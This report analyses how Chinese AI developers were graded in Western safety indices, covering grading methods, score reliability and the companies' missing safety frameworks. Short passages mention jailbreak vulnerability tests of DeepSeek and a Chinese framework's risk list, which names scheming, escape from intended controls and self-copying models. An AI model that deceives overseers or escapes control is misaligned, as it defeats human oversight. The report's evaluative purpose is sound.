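# How Chinese AI Developers Fared in Western Safety Indices, and Why

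## The indices and the Chinese companies they grade

An AI safety index is a public scorecard for the companies that build advanced AI. Its publisher lists what a careful developer ought to do, collects evidence on which companies do it, and publishes their marks. The evidence can be a policy document, a test result, a lawsuit or a company's answers to a questionnaire. Nobody is legally required to act on the results, but publishers hope that poor marks will embarrass companies into doing better and that companies will compete for good ones.

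Western organisations publish the best-known indices, and Chinese developers have mostly ranked in the lower half of them. In the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), no company earned more than a C+. Of the three Chinese companies in it, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- and DeepSeek received an F. Elon Musk's American AI company, xAI, and the French developer Mistral also failed, with Mistral finishing last.

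### What the two indices measure

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. FLI also campaigns, and its index reflects this. One criterion is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable.

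The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published four editions of its safety index so far, in December 2024, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. The first covered six companies, and each later edition covered one more than the last. The Winter 2025 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), assessed eight companies on 35 criteria, which FLI calls indicators. The Summer 2026 edition assessed nine companies on 37 indicators. For every indicator, FLI's staff collect evidence on each company, mostly from public documents but also from a survey they send to the companies. A panel of outside experts reads the evidence and awards letter grades. These grades are judgements, and two experts with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about how much a missing policy matters.

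The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) is closer to a checklist. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, like the one behind a chatbot, that people build other products on. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have scored the developers of such models since 2023, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 indicators worth a point each. Thirty-four cover what goes into a model, such as training data, human labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release. The remaining 36 cover who uses the model after release, under what rules, and how the company handles misuse.

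Nearly all of those 100 points depend on whether the company has disclosed something publicly. Both indices cover whistleblowing, for example, but the FMTI awards its point for disclosing a whistleblower protection policy, while FLI's reviewers also judge how good the policy is and whether employees seem able to raise concerns safely. Similarly, the FMTI awards a point for disclosing risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company promises to act, even if they are badly chosen. In principle, a developer could score very well on the FMTI with a model that has alarming risks, as long as it documented them. This is reasonable for a transparency index, but it means the scores don't measure safety.

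The 2025 edition of the FMTI was the first to include Chinese companies. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, against an average of 41 across the 13 companies. Z.ai was not included, so the FMTI covers only two of the three Chinese companies that FLI grades.

### The three graded companies and the selection rule

Z.ai, a Beijing company that still uses the name Zhipu AI in China, develops the GLM models. The first two editions of the FLI index list it as Zhipu AI, and the editions since Winter 2025 list it as Z.ai. Its standing has risen quickly. In June, *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. In November, TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) covered the release of GLM-5.4, which can also interpret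 images. Z.ai's current grade does not reflect GLM-5.4 because FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, became famous outside China in January 2025 with R1, a publicly downloadable model trained to reason at length before answering. Its V4 model followed in 2026.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, for the Qwen family of models. The FMTI lists the company as Alibaba. The Qwen team and Alibaba's security team share the safety work, and FLI lists this arrangement among the company's strengths.

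These three are a fraction of the Chinese industry. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, examined nine leading Chinese developers, including these three, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). FLI has not graded the other six, which are ByteDance (the creator of TikTok), the internet groups Tencent and Baidu, and the younger firms Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun.

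FLI mainly looks for companies that have released the most capable models, or that did so in the past and are still investing heavily in new ones. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff started from the 11 April 2026 leaderboard of Arena, a website that ranks models by the votes of users who compare their answers. They also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier systems, meaning the most advanced ones, and they wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral is the only European company in the index.

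DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the cut-off, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research aimed at superintelligence. V4 came out after the cut-off, so DeepSeek might have qualified without an exception if the date had been slightly later.

Selecting companies by capability makes sense if the aim is to watch those most likely to build something dangerous, but it does not produce a representative sample of Chinese AI companies. The grades of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud don't show whether ByteDance or Tencent would do better or worse.

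### Terms that recur in the criteria

A safety framework is a company's published policy on severe risks. It names the risks (typically including help with making biological weapons), sets thresholds that trigger action, and specifies the safeguards required at each threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one. The pressure to write them comes partly from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that signed these Seoul commitments, including Z.ai, promised to publish safety frameworks.

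A threshold is of little use unless somebody measures the model against it. Dangerous-capability evaluations do this by testing whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. To find the worst the model can do, testers may use a version without trained-in refusals and let it use software tools.

A safety benchmark is a standard set of prompts or tasks used to score how a model behaves, for example how often it refuses harmful requests. FLI uses several, including Stanford's HELM Safety. A very capable model that reliably refuses such requests can easily score well on a benchmark and still have worrying evaluation results. A weak model that agrees to everything would score badly on the benchmark but raise little concern in the evaluation.

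Open weights are model parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, that anyone can download, run and modify. All three graded Chinese companies release models this way. For example, *China's Z.ai ramps up AI rivalry with Anthropic, OpenAI via GLM-5.2* (Chen, 2026) describes GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. Hall pointed out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of such models shows the limits of safeguards that the developer controls. Once somebody runs the model on their own machines, the developer can no longer watch what they do with it or close their account. But open weights also let outside researchers study a model without asking permission.

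Openness affects a company's grades differently on the two indices. A company earns a point on the FMTI for releasing its weights, but one FLI indicator credits companies for preventing users from disabling a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training on new examples). A company probably can't do much to prevent that once it has released the weights.

### The six domains of the FLI index

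FLI sorts its 37 indicators into six domains, and each company receives a separate letter grade in every domain.

| Domain | Indicators | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests of current models for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders, and rewards for people who report flaws |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmark scores, protection of safeguards and user data, watermarking, real incidents and military use |
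| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How well the published framework identifies, measures and treats risks, and who has authority over it |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy, internal controls and research for AI that could match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Whether the company's legal structure puts safety before profit, and whether staff can report concerns |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models, risks and incidents, signed pledges, and conduct towards regulation |

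Only four of the 37 indicators are safety benchmarks, and all four are in the Current Harms domain. That domain also covers documented incidents, so a company can lose marks for something its product did in use. Most of the rest of the index depends on what a company has published, signed or told FLI in the survey, so a developer that had done none of these would get a poor overall grade even if its models behaved well.

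### What a low grade could mean

A company can therefore get a D- for different reasons. Its models may be unsafe because they comply with harmful requests or lose their safeguards easily. Its practices may be unsafe, for example if it releases models without testing them for dangerous capabilities or if nobody inside has the power to stop a launch. Or it may take sensible precautions but not publish them.

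The Future of Life Institute (FLI) acknowledges, as a limit of its index, that it is difficult to tell "poor transparency" from "poor strategy and implementation", so a company that does careful safety work but doesn't publish it can look much like a careless one. FLI also cannot check most of what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are truthful, so a company that writes good documents may look safer than it is.

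This is harder with the Chinese companies. Reviewers used to American and European firms expect voluntary policies and public documents, and a company that works mainly to satisfy its own government's rules may have fewer of those to show. FLI tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a short summary of Chinese regulation for every domain. The summary covers only what companies are supposed to do, so reviewers still have to guess what each company actually does.

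SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model for only 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of the 31 had such a result at or before launch. For 813 models it found no safety disclosure at all. A count this large must include many minor releases, so the percentage may understate disclosure for the most important models. The companies could also have run tests privately, as China Economic Review noted.

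A low grade for missing test results may mean that a company tested its models but didn't publish the results, or that it released powerful models without finding out what they can do, which is much worse. The question is therefore how much the Chinese companies' grades reflect unsafe models, unsafe practices, and practices that nobody outside the companies has been able to see.

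## How the grades are calculated and what the Chinese companies received

### From evidence to letters

FLI's staff arrange the evidence they collect in grading sheets, one for each domain. Each is a long table that shows the evidence on all the companies side by side, with links to the original documents. The staff also explain what each indicator covers and why FLI included it, and they highlight anything that came from a company's survey answers.

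FLI sends the sheets to a panel made up mostly of machine learning professors and AI governance specialists. Each reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain, from A+ to F, and may add a short justification. Reviewers don't mark individual indicators. They grade only the domains they know well, so a domain grade can rest on the opinions of a few people. In Winter 2025, FLI required at least three reviewers per domain, out of a panel of eight.

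Reviewers compare each company with a fixed standard, not with its competitors, so in principle every company could get an A. The Risk Assessment scale in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (December 2024) is typical. An A required a detailed understanding of all the risks of a company's systems, with outside verification. A C meant a serious effort with notable limitations. A D meant that the company's assessments were "insufficient to gauge risk levels", and an F meant that it had "not seriously engaged in risk assessment". It's hard to say whether the description of a D or an F better fits a company that publishes almost nothing, and this matters a good deal for the Chinese companies.

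Reviewers also decide for themselves how much each indicator counts within its domain. One may give the most weight to dangerous-capability evaluations, and another to whether outsiders checked the results. FLI wants experts to use their judgement but admits that this makes the grades less consistent between reviewers and between domains.

### From letters to a score

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) converts reviewers' letter grades into numbers using the American grade-point scale. An A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, a B+ 3.3 and so on, down to 1.0 for a D, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. A company's score in each domain is the average of its reviewers' numbers, and its overall score is the "unweighted average across all six domains" (FLI, Summer 2025).

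In the Winter 2025 edition, each of the eight companies' overall scores matches the average of its six domain scores, to within rounding error. Z.ai, for example, scored 1.50 for Risk Assessment, 1.00 for Current Harms, 0.88 for Safety Frameworks, 0.33 for Existential Safety, 1.08 for Governance & Accountability and 1.92 for Information Sharing. The average is 1.12, which is the overall score that FLI published.

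A plain average of domains gives some indicators more weight than others. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, but Safety Frameworks has four indicators and Information Sharing has ten, so an indicator about safety frameworks tends to carry two and a half times as much weight as one about information sharing. The choice of weighting can change the companies' ranking. If FLI had weighted the Winter 2025 domains by their number of indicators, Alibaba Cloud would have scored 1.11 and Meta 1.08, and Meta would have come last instead of Alibaba Cloud. There's no strong reason to prefer either weighting.

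In the first edition, companies that didn't engage with the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) survey also lost one grade step in the domain that is now Information Sharing. Z.ai avoided this penalty by answering. FLI also planned a small bonus for Z.ai and xAI, because it thought that larger companies with stronger models should meet a higher standard. It told the reviewers about the bonus in their grading sheets but then dropped it for simplicity. FLI says that dropping it did not affect the ranking. That can only be right if the bonus was worth less overall than the third of a point that FLI mentions, because a third of a point would have lifted Z.ai's 1.11 above OpenAI's 1.32.

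### How FLI rounds

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't explain how it converts an average back into a letter, but its published grades strongly suggest that it rounds down, giving each average the highest letter whose value it reaches. In Winter 2025, Google DeepMind's 2.68 for Risk Assessment became a C+, although it was only 0.02 short of a B-. DeepSeek's 1.67 for Current Harms became a D+, and Alibaba Cloud's overall 0.98 became a D-. The one exception appears to be a mistake in the Summer 2026 report, where the text lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C+ but the tables list it as a C, which is consistent with rounding down.

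Rounding down matters most at the bottom of the scale. Neighbouring letters are usually 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but an F covers everything below 0.7. A company that gets a few D's and fails the other domains can therefore receive the same overall F as a company that fails every domain.

If FLI rounded to the nearest letter instead, DeepSeek's two failing scores, 0.37 and 0.47, would both become a D-, as would Z.ai's 0.62 from Summer 2025 and xAI's 0.65 from Summer 2026. Mistral would then be the only company with an F in the latest edition. The underlying scores would be no better, but a newspaper reader who sees that a company "failed" may assume that somebody chose the pass mark for a reason, when the 0.7 cutoff is only the value of a D-.

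### The overall grades

| Edition | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Last place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | D (1.11), 4th of 6 | – | – | Meta, F (0.65) |
| Summer 2025 | F (0.62), 6th of 7 | F (0.37), 7th of 7 | – | DeepSeek, F (0.37) |
| Winter 2025 | D (1.12), 5th of 8 | D (1.02), 7th of 8 | D- (0.98), 8th of 8 | Alibaba Cloud, D- (0.98) |
| Summer 2026 | D- (0.88), 5th of 9 | F (0.47), 8th of 9 | D- (0.87), 6th of 9 | Mistral, F (0.33) |

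A dash means that FLI did not include the company in that edition.

Chinese companies came last only in the two 2025 editions. Z.ai and DeepSeek took the last two places in Summer 2025, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did in Winter 2025. Z.ai finished above Meta in Winter 2025 and above both Meta and xAI in December 2024. In Summer 2026, Mistral came last, and xAI fell below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

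Press coverage has partly reflected this. The headline of Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI among the companies with the worst grades in Winter 2025, but omitted Alibaba Cloud, which had the lowest score of all. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) listed one American, one Chinese and one European company as failing in Summer 2026.

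FLI concluded from the Summer 2026 results that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", which is a fair description of the bottom of the table. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places in every edition, and the gap between third place and the best Chinese company, Z.ai, grew from 0.21 in December 2024 to 1.13 in Summer 2026.

### The domain grades

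FLI published a numerical score for every domain in Winter 2025 but only letters in Summer 2026.

| Domain | Z.ai, Winter 2025 | Z.ai, Summer 2026 | DeepSeek, Winter 2025 | DeepSeek, Summer 2026 | Alibaba Cloud, Winter 2025 | Alibaba Cloud, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | D+ (1.50) | F | D (1.00) | F | D (1.00) | F |
| Current Harms | D (1.00) | C- | D+ (1.67) | D- | D+ (1.43) | C- |
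| Safety Frameworks | D- (0.88) | D- | F (0.55) | F | F (0.55) | D- |
| Existential Safety | F (0.33) | F | F (0.00) | F | F (0.00) | F |
| Governance & Accountability | D (1.08) | F | D (1.14) | F | D+ (1.34) | D- |
| Information Sharing | C- (1.92) | D | C- (1.74) | D- | D+ (1.54) | D |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both improved in Current Harms, the domain that contains the safety benchmarks, but their overall scores fell. Their C- in Current Harms was better than the grades of Meta, xAI and Mistral. Their overall scores fell because they did worse in Risk Assessment, Governance & Accountability and Information Sharing, where reviewers rely mainly on what a company has published or disclosed. DeepSeek did worse in those three domains and in Current Harms.

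### How reliable small differences are

FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential so that the reviewers can be candid, and it gives no margin of error. Readers therefore can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed. A domain score of 1.00 could come from three Ds, or from one B and two Fs. Readers can infer the individual grades only when the average is extreme. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.00 for Existential Safety in Winter 2025, so every reviewer who graded that domain must have given both companies an F.

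If one of five reviewers grading a domain gives a company a D instead of a D-, the company's domain score rises by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01. That equals the difference between Z.ai's 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87 in Summer 2026. Giving a D- instead of an F raises the overall score by 0.02, because that step is more than twice as large. Companies near the bottom of the scale get a lot of D-'s and F's, so their scores are probably noisier than those of the leaders.

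FLI's own calculations don't support this much precision either. Z.ai's six published domain scores from December 2024 average 1.125, but FLI gave it an overall score of 1.11. Meta's average 0.667, but its published overall score was 0.65. Rounding in the domain scores could explain a difference of only about 0.005. These errors matter little on their own, but they are larger than the gap between fifth and sixth place in the latest edition, so the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud isn't meaningful.

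Somewhat larger gaps are also unreliable. With five reviewers per domain, one strict reviewer who marked a company a full letter lower in every domain would reduce its overall score by 0.2. In Winter 2025, only 0.19 separated xAI in fourth place from Alibaba Cloud in eighth. FLI said these five companies were closely clustered, and it's probably best to treat them as tied.

The gap between the Chinese companies and the leaders is too large to come from disagreement about borderline cases. To match Google DeepMind in Summer 2026, Z.ai would have needed grades more than a full letter higher on average across all six domains. The gap could still come from something that all the reviewers share, such as an expectation that a careful company publishes its policies.

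### Comparing one edition with another

The indicators and the review panel change slightly with each edition. FLI used 42 indicators in December 2024, then 33, 35 and 37 in the next three editions. The panel had seven members, then six, eight and seven, and only David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell served on all four panels.

The models also change between editions. Z.ai's flagship was GLM-4 in December 2024 and GLM-4.6 in Winter 2025. The company's overall score was nearly the same in both editions (1.11 and 1.12), although its Current Harms score fell from 1.50 to 1.00 and its Safety Frameworks score more than doubled from a very low base. FLI also rewrote much of the index between the two editions.

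Letter grades can make small changes look larger. In Summer 2026, OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03. Z.ai's score fell by 0.24, and its grade also dropped one step, from a D to a D-. Ranks can mislead too, because a company can move up while its score falls. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11, but it rose from last place to sixth because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell much further and Mistral joined the index below it.

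Comparing each company's change with everyone else's works better. The eight companies in both of the latest editions saw their scores fall by 0.16 on average. Z.ai's score fell slightly more than that and Alibaba Cloud's slightly less. Since nobody outside the panel knows how much stricter the Summer 2026 reviewers were, neither change is good evidence that the company became less careful.

The change from Summer 2025 to Winter 2025 is harder to dismiss, because Z.ai gained 0.50 and DeepSeek 0.65, while the five Western companies gained 0.11 on average. One likely reason is that the Future of Life Institute changed how it presented the Chinese companies. In Summer 2025 it had warned readers that its index rewards norms that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture.

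In the next edition, FLI added the summaries of Chinese regulation to every grading sheet to "reduce systematic bias in grading". Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Yi Zeng also joined the panel. Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, was the first member to work in China. FLI doesn't reveal how either new reviewer graded.

If the summaries caused the jump, then the Summer 2025 grades were too harsh by FLI's own standards, and the two F's deserve less attention than they got. But the summaries can't fully explain the changes in scores, because FLI kept them in Summer 2026, Zeng stayed on the panel, and the Chinese companies' scores still fell.

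### DeepSeek's rise and fall

DeepSeek had the biggest swings of any company in the index, from 0.37 to 1.02 and back down to 0.47 in a single year.

DeepSeek started even lower than its letter grades suggest. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published two versions of its Summer 2025 grade for Current Harms, a D in the report and a D- on the website. Only the D- fits DeepSeek's overall score. A D is worth at least 1.0 and DeepSeek's D+ for Governance & Accountability at least 1.3, so the average across the six domains would have been at least 0.38, above its overall score, even if the other four had scored zero. With a D-, those four domains can have added no more than about 0.25 points in total, so DeepSeek must have scored almost nothing for Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety and Information Sharing.

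Half a year later, DeepSeek scored 1.74 for Information Sharing and 1.00 for Risk Assessment. The change can't be due to a new generation of model, because FLI was still assessing DeepSeek on R1, which came out before FLI began collecting evidence for the Summer 2025 edition. FLI did report some real progress. DeepSeek's employees had begun to speak more openly about the risks of frontier AI, and the company had contributed to national safety standards. Reviewers also gave the Chinese companies credit for watermarking and incident reporting, but Chinese law requires both, so we can learn little from them about DeepSeek's own choices.

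Changes to the index may also have helped. FLI added three indicators to Information Sharing and moved its lobbying indicator there from Governance & Accountability. It also removed two robustness tests from Current Harms because it couldn't repeat them on newer models. One was a Cisco evaluation of how easily automated attacks could jailbreak a model, or trick it into ignoring its safeguards. In Summer 2025, FLI's first recommendation to DeepSeek had been to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability". The replacement benchmark also covers jailbreaks, but it mixes them with deception, overconfidence and other behaviours, so vulnerability to jailbreaks would probably lower a model's score less.

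FLI gives less explanation for DeepSeek's fall in Information Sharing, from a C- in Winter 2025 to a D- in Summer 2026. The domain's ten indicators stayed the same. In its Summer 2026 discussion of the domain, FLI didn't mention DeepSeek or repeat the earlier praise for the company's work on standards.

DeepSeek had no public whistleblowing policy in either edition, yet its grade for Governance & Accountability fell from a D to an F. The reviewers disagreed about how to treat this kind of gap. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. Something similar seems to have happened in Risk Assessment, where DeepSeek also fell from a D to an F. In Winter 2025 FLI was still urging DeepSeek to establish "basic model evaluations", and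 in Summer 2026 it wrote that DeepSeek and several others offered little of substance to assess.

Current Harms is the exception, because FLI cites benchmark results for that domain. In Winter 2025 DeepSeek had the best Current Harms score outside the top three companies. In Summer 2026 it got a D-, and FLI reported that DeepSeek and Mistral had done significantly worse on the benchmarks than the other companies. This may well be a real difference in how the models behave, although FLI had also added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the domain. Current Harms can explain only about 0.11 to 0.16 of the 0.55 points that DeepSeek lost overall. At least 70% of the fall came from other domains, where there is little published evidence of any change.

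DeepSeek published little throughout, and it probably didn't become much more careful in 2025 and then much more careless in 2026. The reviewers seem to have varied in how much credit they gave it for obeying Chinese rules and how heavily they marked it down for disclosing little. The Future of Life Institute's own advice supports this reading. Its current page for the index gives DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud the same three recommendations, word for word, although DeepSeek's score is only about half that of the other two. The institute asks each company to publish a safety framework and governance structure, do safety research beyond what regulators require, and set up a whistleblowing policy.

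## Safety frameworks and plans for extreme risks

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework when FLI stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, and this largely determined their grades in the Safety Frameworks domain. It also left reviewers with little to read for the Existential Safety domain.

### What earns credit in a framework

The Future of Life Institute takes its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. SaferAI also shares its evidence. The four parts of the criteria are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses the same four parts to assess 12 companies, with 65 weighted criteria that borrow from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

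Risk identification means working out what could go wrong. A company earns credit for covering known dangers, for searching for new ones, and for threat modelling, which means tracing step by step how a model could lead to a disaster. OpenAI, for example, tracks three kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It adds a new one only if it can describe a plausible path to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

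Risk analysis and evaluation turns these worries into limits that a company can check. SaferAI wants the limits written as "if-then" pairs, so that if a model reaches a given level of danger, a given protection must be in place. Google DeepMind got credit for something similar in its framework, which defines several critical capability levels and recommends how well the company should protect the model from theft at each one. It recommends fairly basic security for a model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, and much stronger security for one that could fully automate AI research. But Google DeepMind describes the levels in words, and reviewers complained that companies in general rarely put numbers on their thresholds.

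Risk treatment covers the protections and the evidence that they work. OpenAI staff test each new model that the framework covers and report on what it can do. If a model has crossed a threshold, they write a second report that lists the ways it could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports.

To assess risk governance, reviewers look for a named decision-maker, advisers who can object, audits, board oversight, a culture in which staff can raise concerns, and openness with the public. They gave Anthropic credit for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve relevant decisions to develop or release a model, and for promising a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule the Safety Advisory Group, although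 a board committee can reverse the leadership's decision.

In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers stressed the gap between what companies across the industry had published and what they did. But a published framework still gives outsiders something to hold a company to.

### Z.ai's unkept promise

Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai had promised to publish a framework. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019 as Zhipu AI, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It signed the Seoul commitments under that name in May 2024. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not sign.

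Signatories to the commitments agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would keep the risks below those thresholds, and not to develop or deploy the model if they couldn't. They also agreed to assign responsibility for the commitments within the company and to tell the public how they were carrying them out, except where that would reveal sensitive commercial information. Their safety frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

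Z.ai was 16 months past the deadline when it told the Future of Life Institute, in its survey answers for the Summer 2026 edition, that it had not yet published an official framework. It doesn't appear to have published one since.

Other signatories broke the same promise. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 16 companies signed in May 2024 and four joined later, but only 12 companies had published a policy at the time of the count, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not. Mistral still had none in June 2026. The 12 included Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, so some Asian companies have followed the practice as well as Western ones.

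Z.ai hasn't given a convincing reason for the delay. When FLI asked whether it had a plan for keeping human-level AI safe and controllable, Z.ai replied that it had an internal one but hadn't published it because the field was developing rapidly and many solutions were still uncertain. That would be a good reason to revise a plan often, but not to withhold it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind revise theirs often, and both are on the third version of their frameworks. Z.ai probably has the money to do the same, since it was worth $7 billion, according to CAISI, when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

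The company may already have much of what it would need. It told FLI that it can withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and return to an earlier version, and that it held a live emergency drill in the past year. It also has a written emergency plan with a named incident commander, staff on duty around the clock, and a way to reach relevant government agencies within 24 hours.

Z.ai gave a stronger answer than OpenAI on one question. It said it has a written policy of notifying a regulator if tests show that a model exceeds the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI said it has no such policy. FLI defined the threshold in its question as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own framework, so either Z.ai has thresholds it keeps private or it answered imprecisely.

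### Why two companies got a D- and DeepSeek an F

On FLI's grading scale, an F is for companies with "no credible framework". Taken literally, that description fits all three Chinese companies in Summer 2026, but only DeepSeek got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-.

The Future of Life Institute says that companies without a framework got some credit for signing safety commitments, and that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a little more for having dedicated safety teams. DeepSeek signed the same Chinese industry pledge as those two companies, so their teams are the more likely reason it did worse. One reviewer dismissed such pledges as "generic and used only as a reference".

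The credit for Z.ai's team looks generous. Z.ai reported more than ten technical staff in its Safety Center, but described their work as immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks and filtering harmful requests. That work is useful but has little to do with deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. The grading sheet for this domain doesn't list a safety team for Alibaba Cloud, so reviewers presumably relied on what they had read elsewhere.

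The same sheet may also have put Z.ai at a disadvantage. It quotes the Seoul commitments as a reference for Mistral, but for Z.ai, which also signed them, it quotes only the weaker Chinese pledge. A reviewer who relied only on the sheet would not have known that Z.ai had agreed to set thresholds. However, a reviewer who did know might have marked Z.ai down for breaking that commitment.

Publishing a poor framework would not have raised these grades much. xAI has published one and got a D, one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. To reach a B-, the best grade in the domain, a company would need the kind of detail Anthropic provides about its thresholds and who is responsible for what.

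### What has changed since June 2026

At the start of December, DeepSeek published a policy on how it will assess and reduce the threats from increasingly powerful models, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The policy imposes stricter safety requirements on the release of DeepSeek's most advanced models. FLI's finding that the company had no framework is therefore out of date. How much a reviewer would raise the F depends on details such as whether outsiders can tell when a model has crossed a threshold and who at DeepSeek can block a release. DeepSeek seems to have published its policy before Z.ai, even though Z.ai promised one at Seoul and DeepSeek did not.

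Z.ai has made at least one decision of the kind that a safety framework should produce. In August 2026 it delayed the open release of GLM-5.3's weights and gave safety as a reason. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reported that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly doing this. Z.ai also said that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor what the model does.

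This is good evidence that Z.ai takes some precautions, and FLI's grade came too early to reflect it. But without a published threshold, nobody outside the company can tell what would lead Z.ai to delay a release again. Only a month earlier, its founder, Tang Jie, had argued that AI security comes from openness, not barriers (Popa, 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). Both positions may be sincere, but they make it hard to predict what Z.ai will do with a more dangerous model.

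### Chinese substitutes for a company framework

The companies' defenders could reply that China has its own documents for this purpose. The three most important are an industry pledge, a model framework from a research laboratory, and guidance from a state standards committee.

The pledge is the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of December 2024, from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed it. They agreed, among other things, to put a leader in charge of AI safety, set up specialised teams to assess risks, test their infrastructure for security holes, protect their data and be more open about what their models can and can't do. One of the seven commitments concerns the abuse of AI "in frontier fields". Another is to test how reliable models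 are in areas such as education, healthcare, finance and law, which reflects a more everyday idea of safety than SaferAI's.

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet divides SaferAI's four parts into 13 criteria, and the Chinese pledge at least touches on seven of them. Its coverage is best on risk treatment, where it touches on both criteria. It doesn't cover finding unknown risks, making thresholds measurable, or four of the six governance criteria: internal challenge, audits, board oversight and safety culture.

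The lack of measurable thresholds is the most serious gap. Companies agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but FLI quotes nothing in the pledge that commits them to hold back a model that exceeds one, whereas the Seoul commitments include a promise to stop.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, written with Concordia AI, comes much closer to what SaferAI asks for. It covers scheming (when a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it), AI research that escapes its intended controls, models that copy themselves, and fraud by groups of AI agents. According to AI45Lab, which publishes updates to the framework, it also includes scales for the severity and likelihood of each risk and recommends repeating the assessments over time. The laboratory used the framework to assess the risks of advanced models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework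 in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and updated the results in February 2026.

On paper, the framework covers risk identification and analysis well, and part of risk treatment. It can't supply governance, because a research laboratory has no power to appoint a risk officer at Alibaba or give DeepSeek's board a veto. FLI's evidence doesn't show that any of the three companies has adopted it. Still, the framework makes their position harder to defend, because a Chinese company that wanted to write its own would not have to start from scratch or copy an American one.

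The Chinese state's guidance is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* of September 2025. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), it was published by China's most influential AI standards body and shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and about loss of control. The framework calls for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that could threaten humanity's survival. It also recommends tight control and full traceability so that nobody can use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. These are largely the same dangers that Western companies' frameworks cover.

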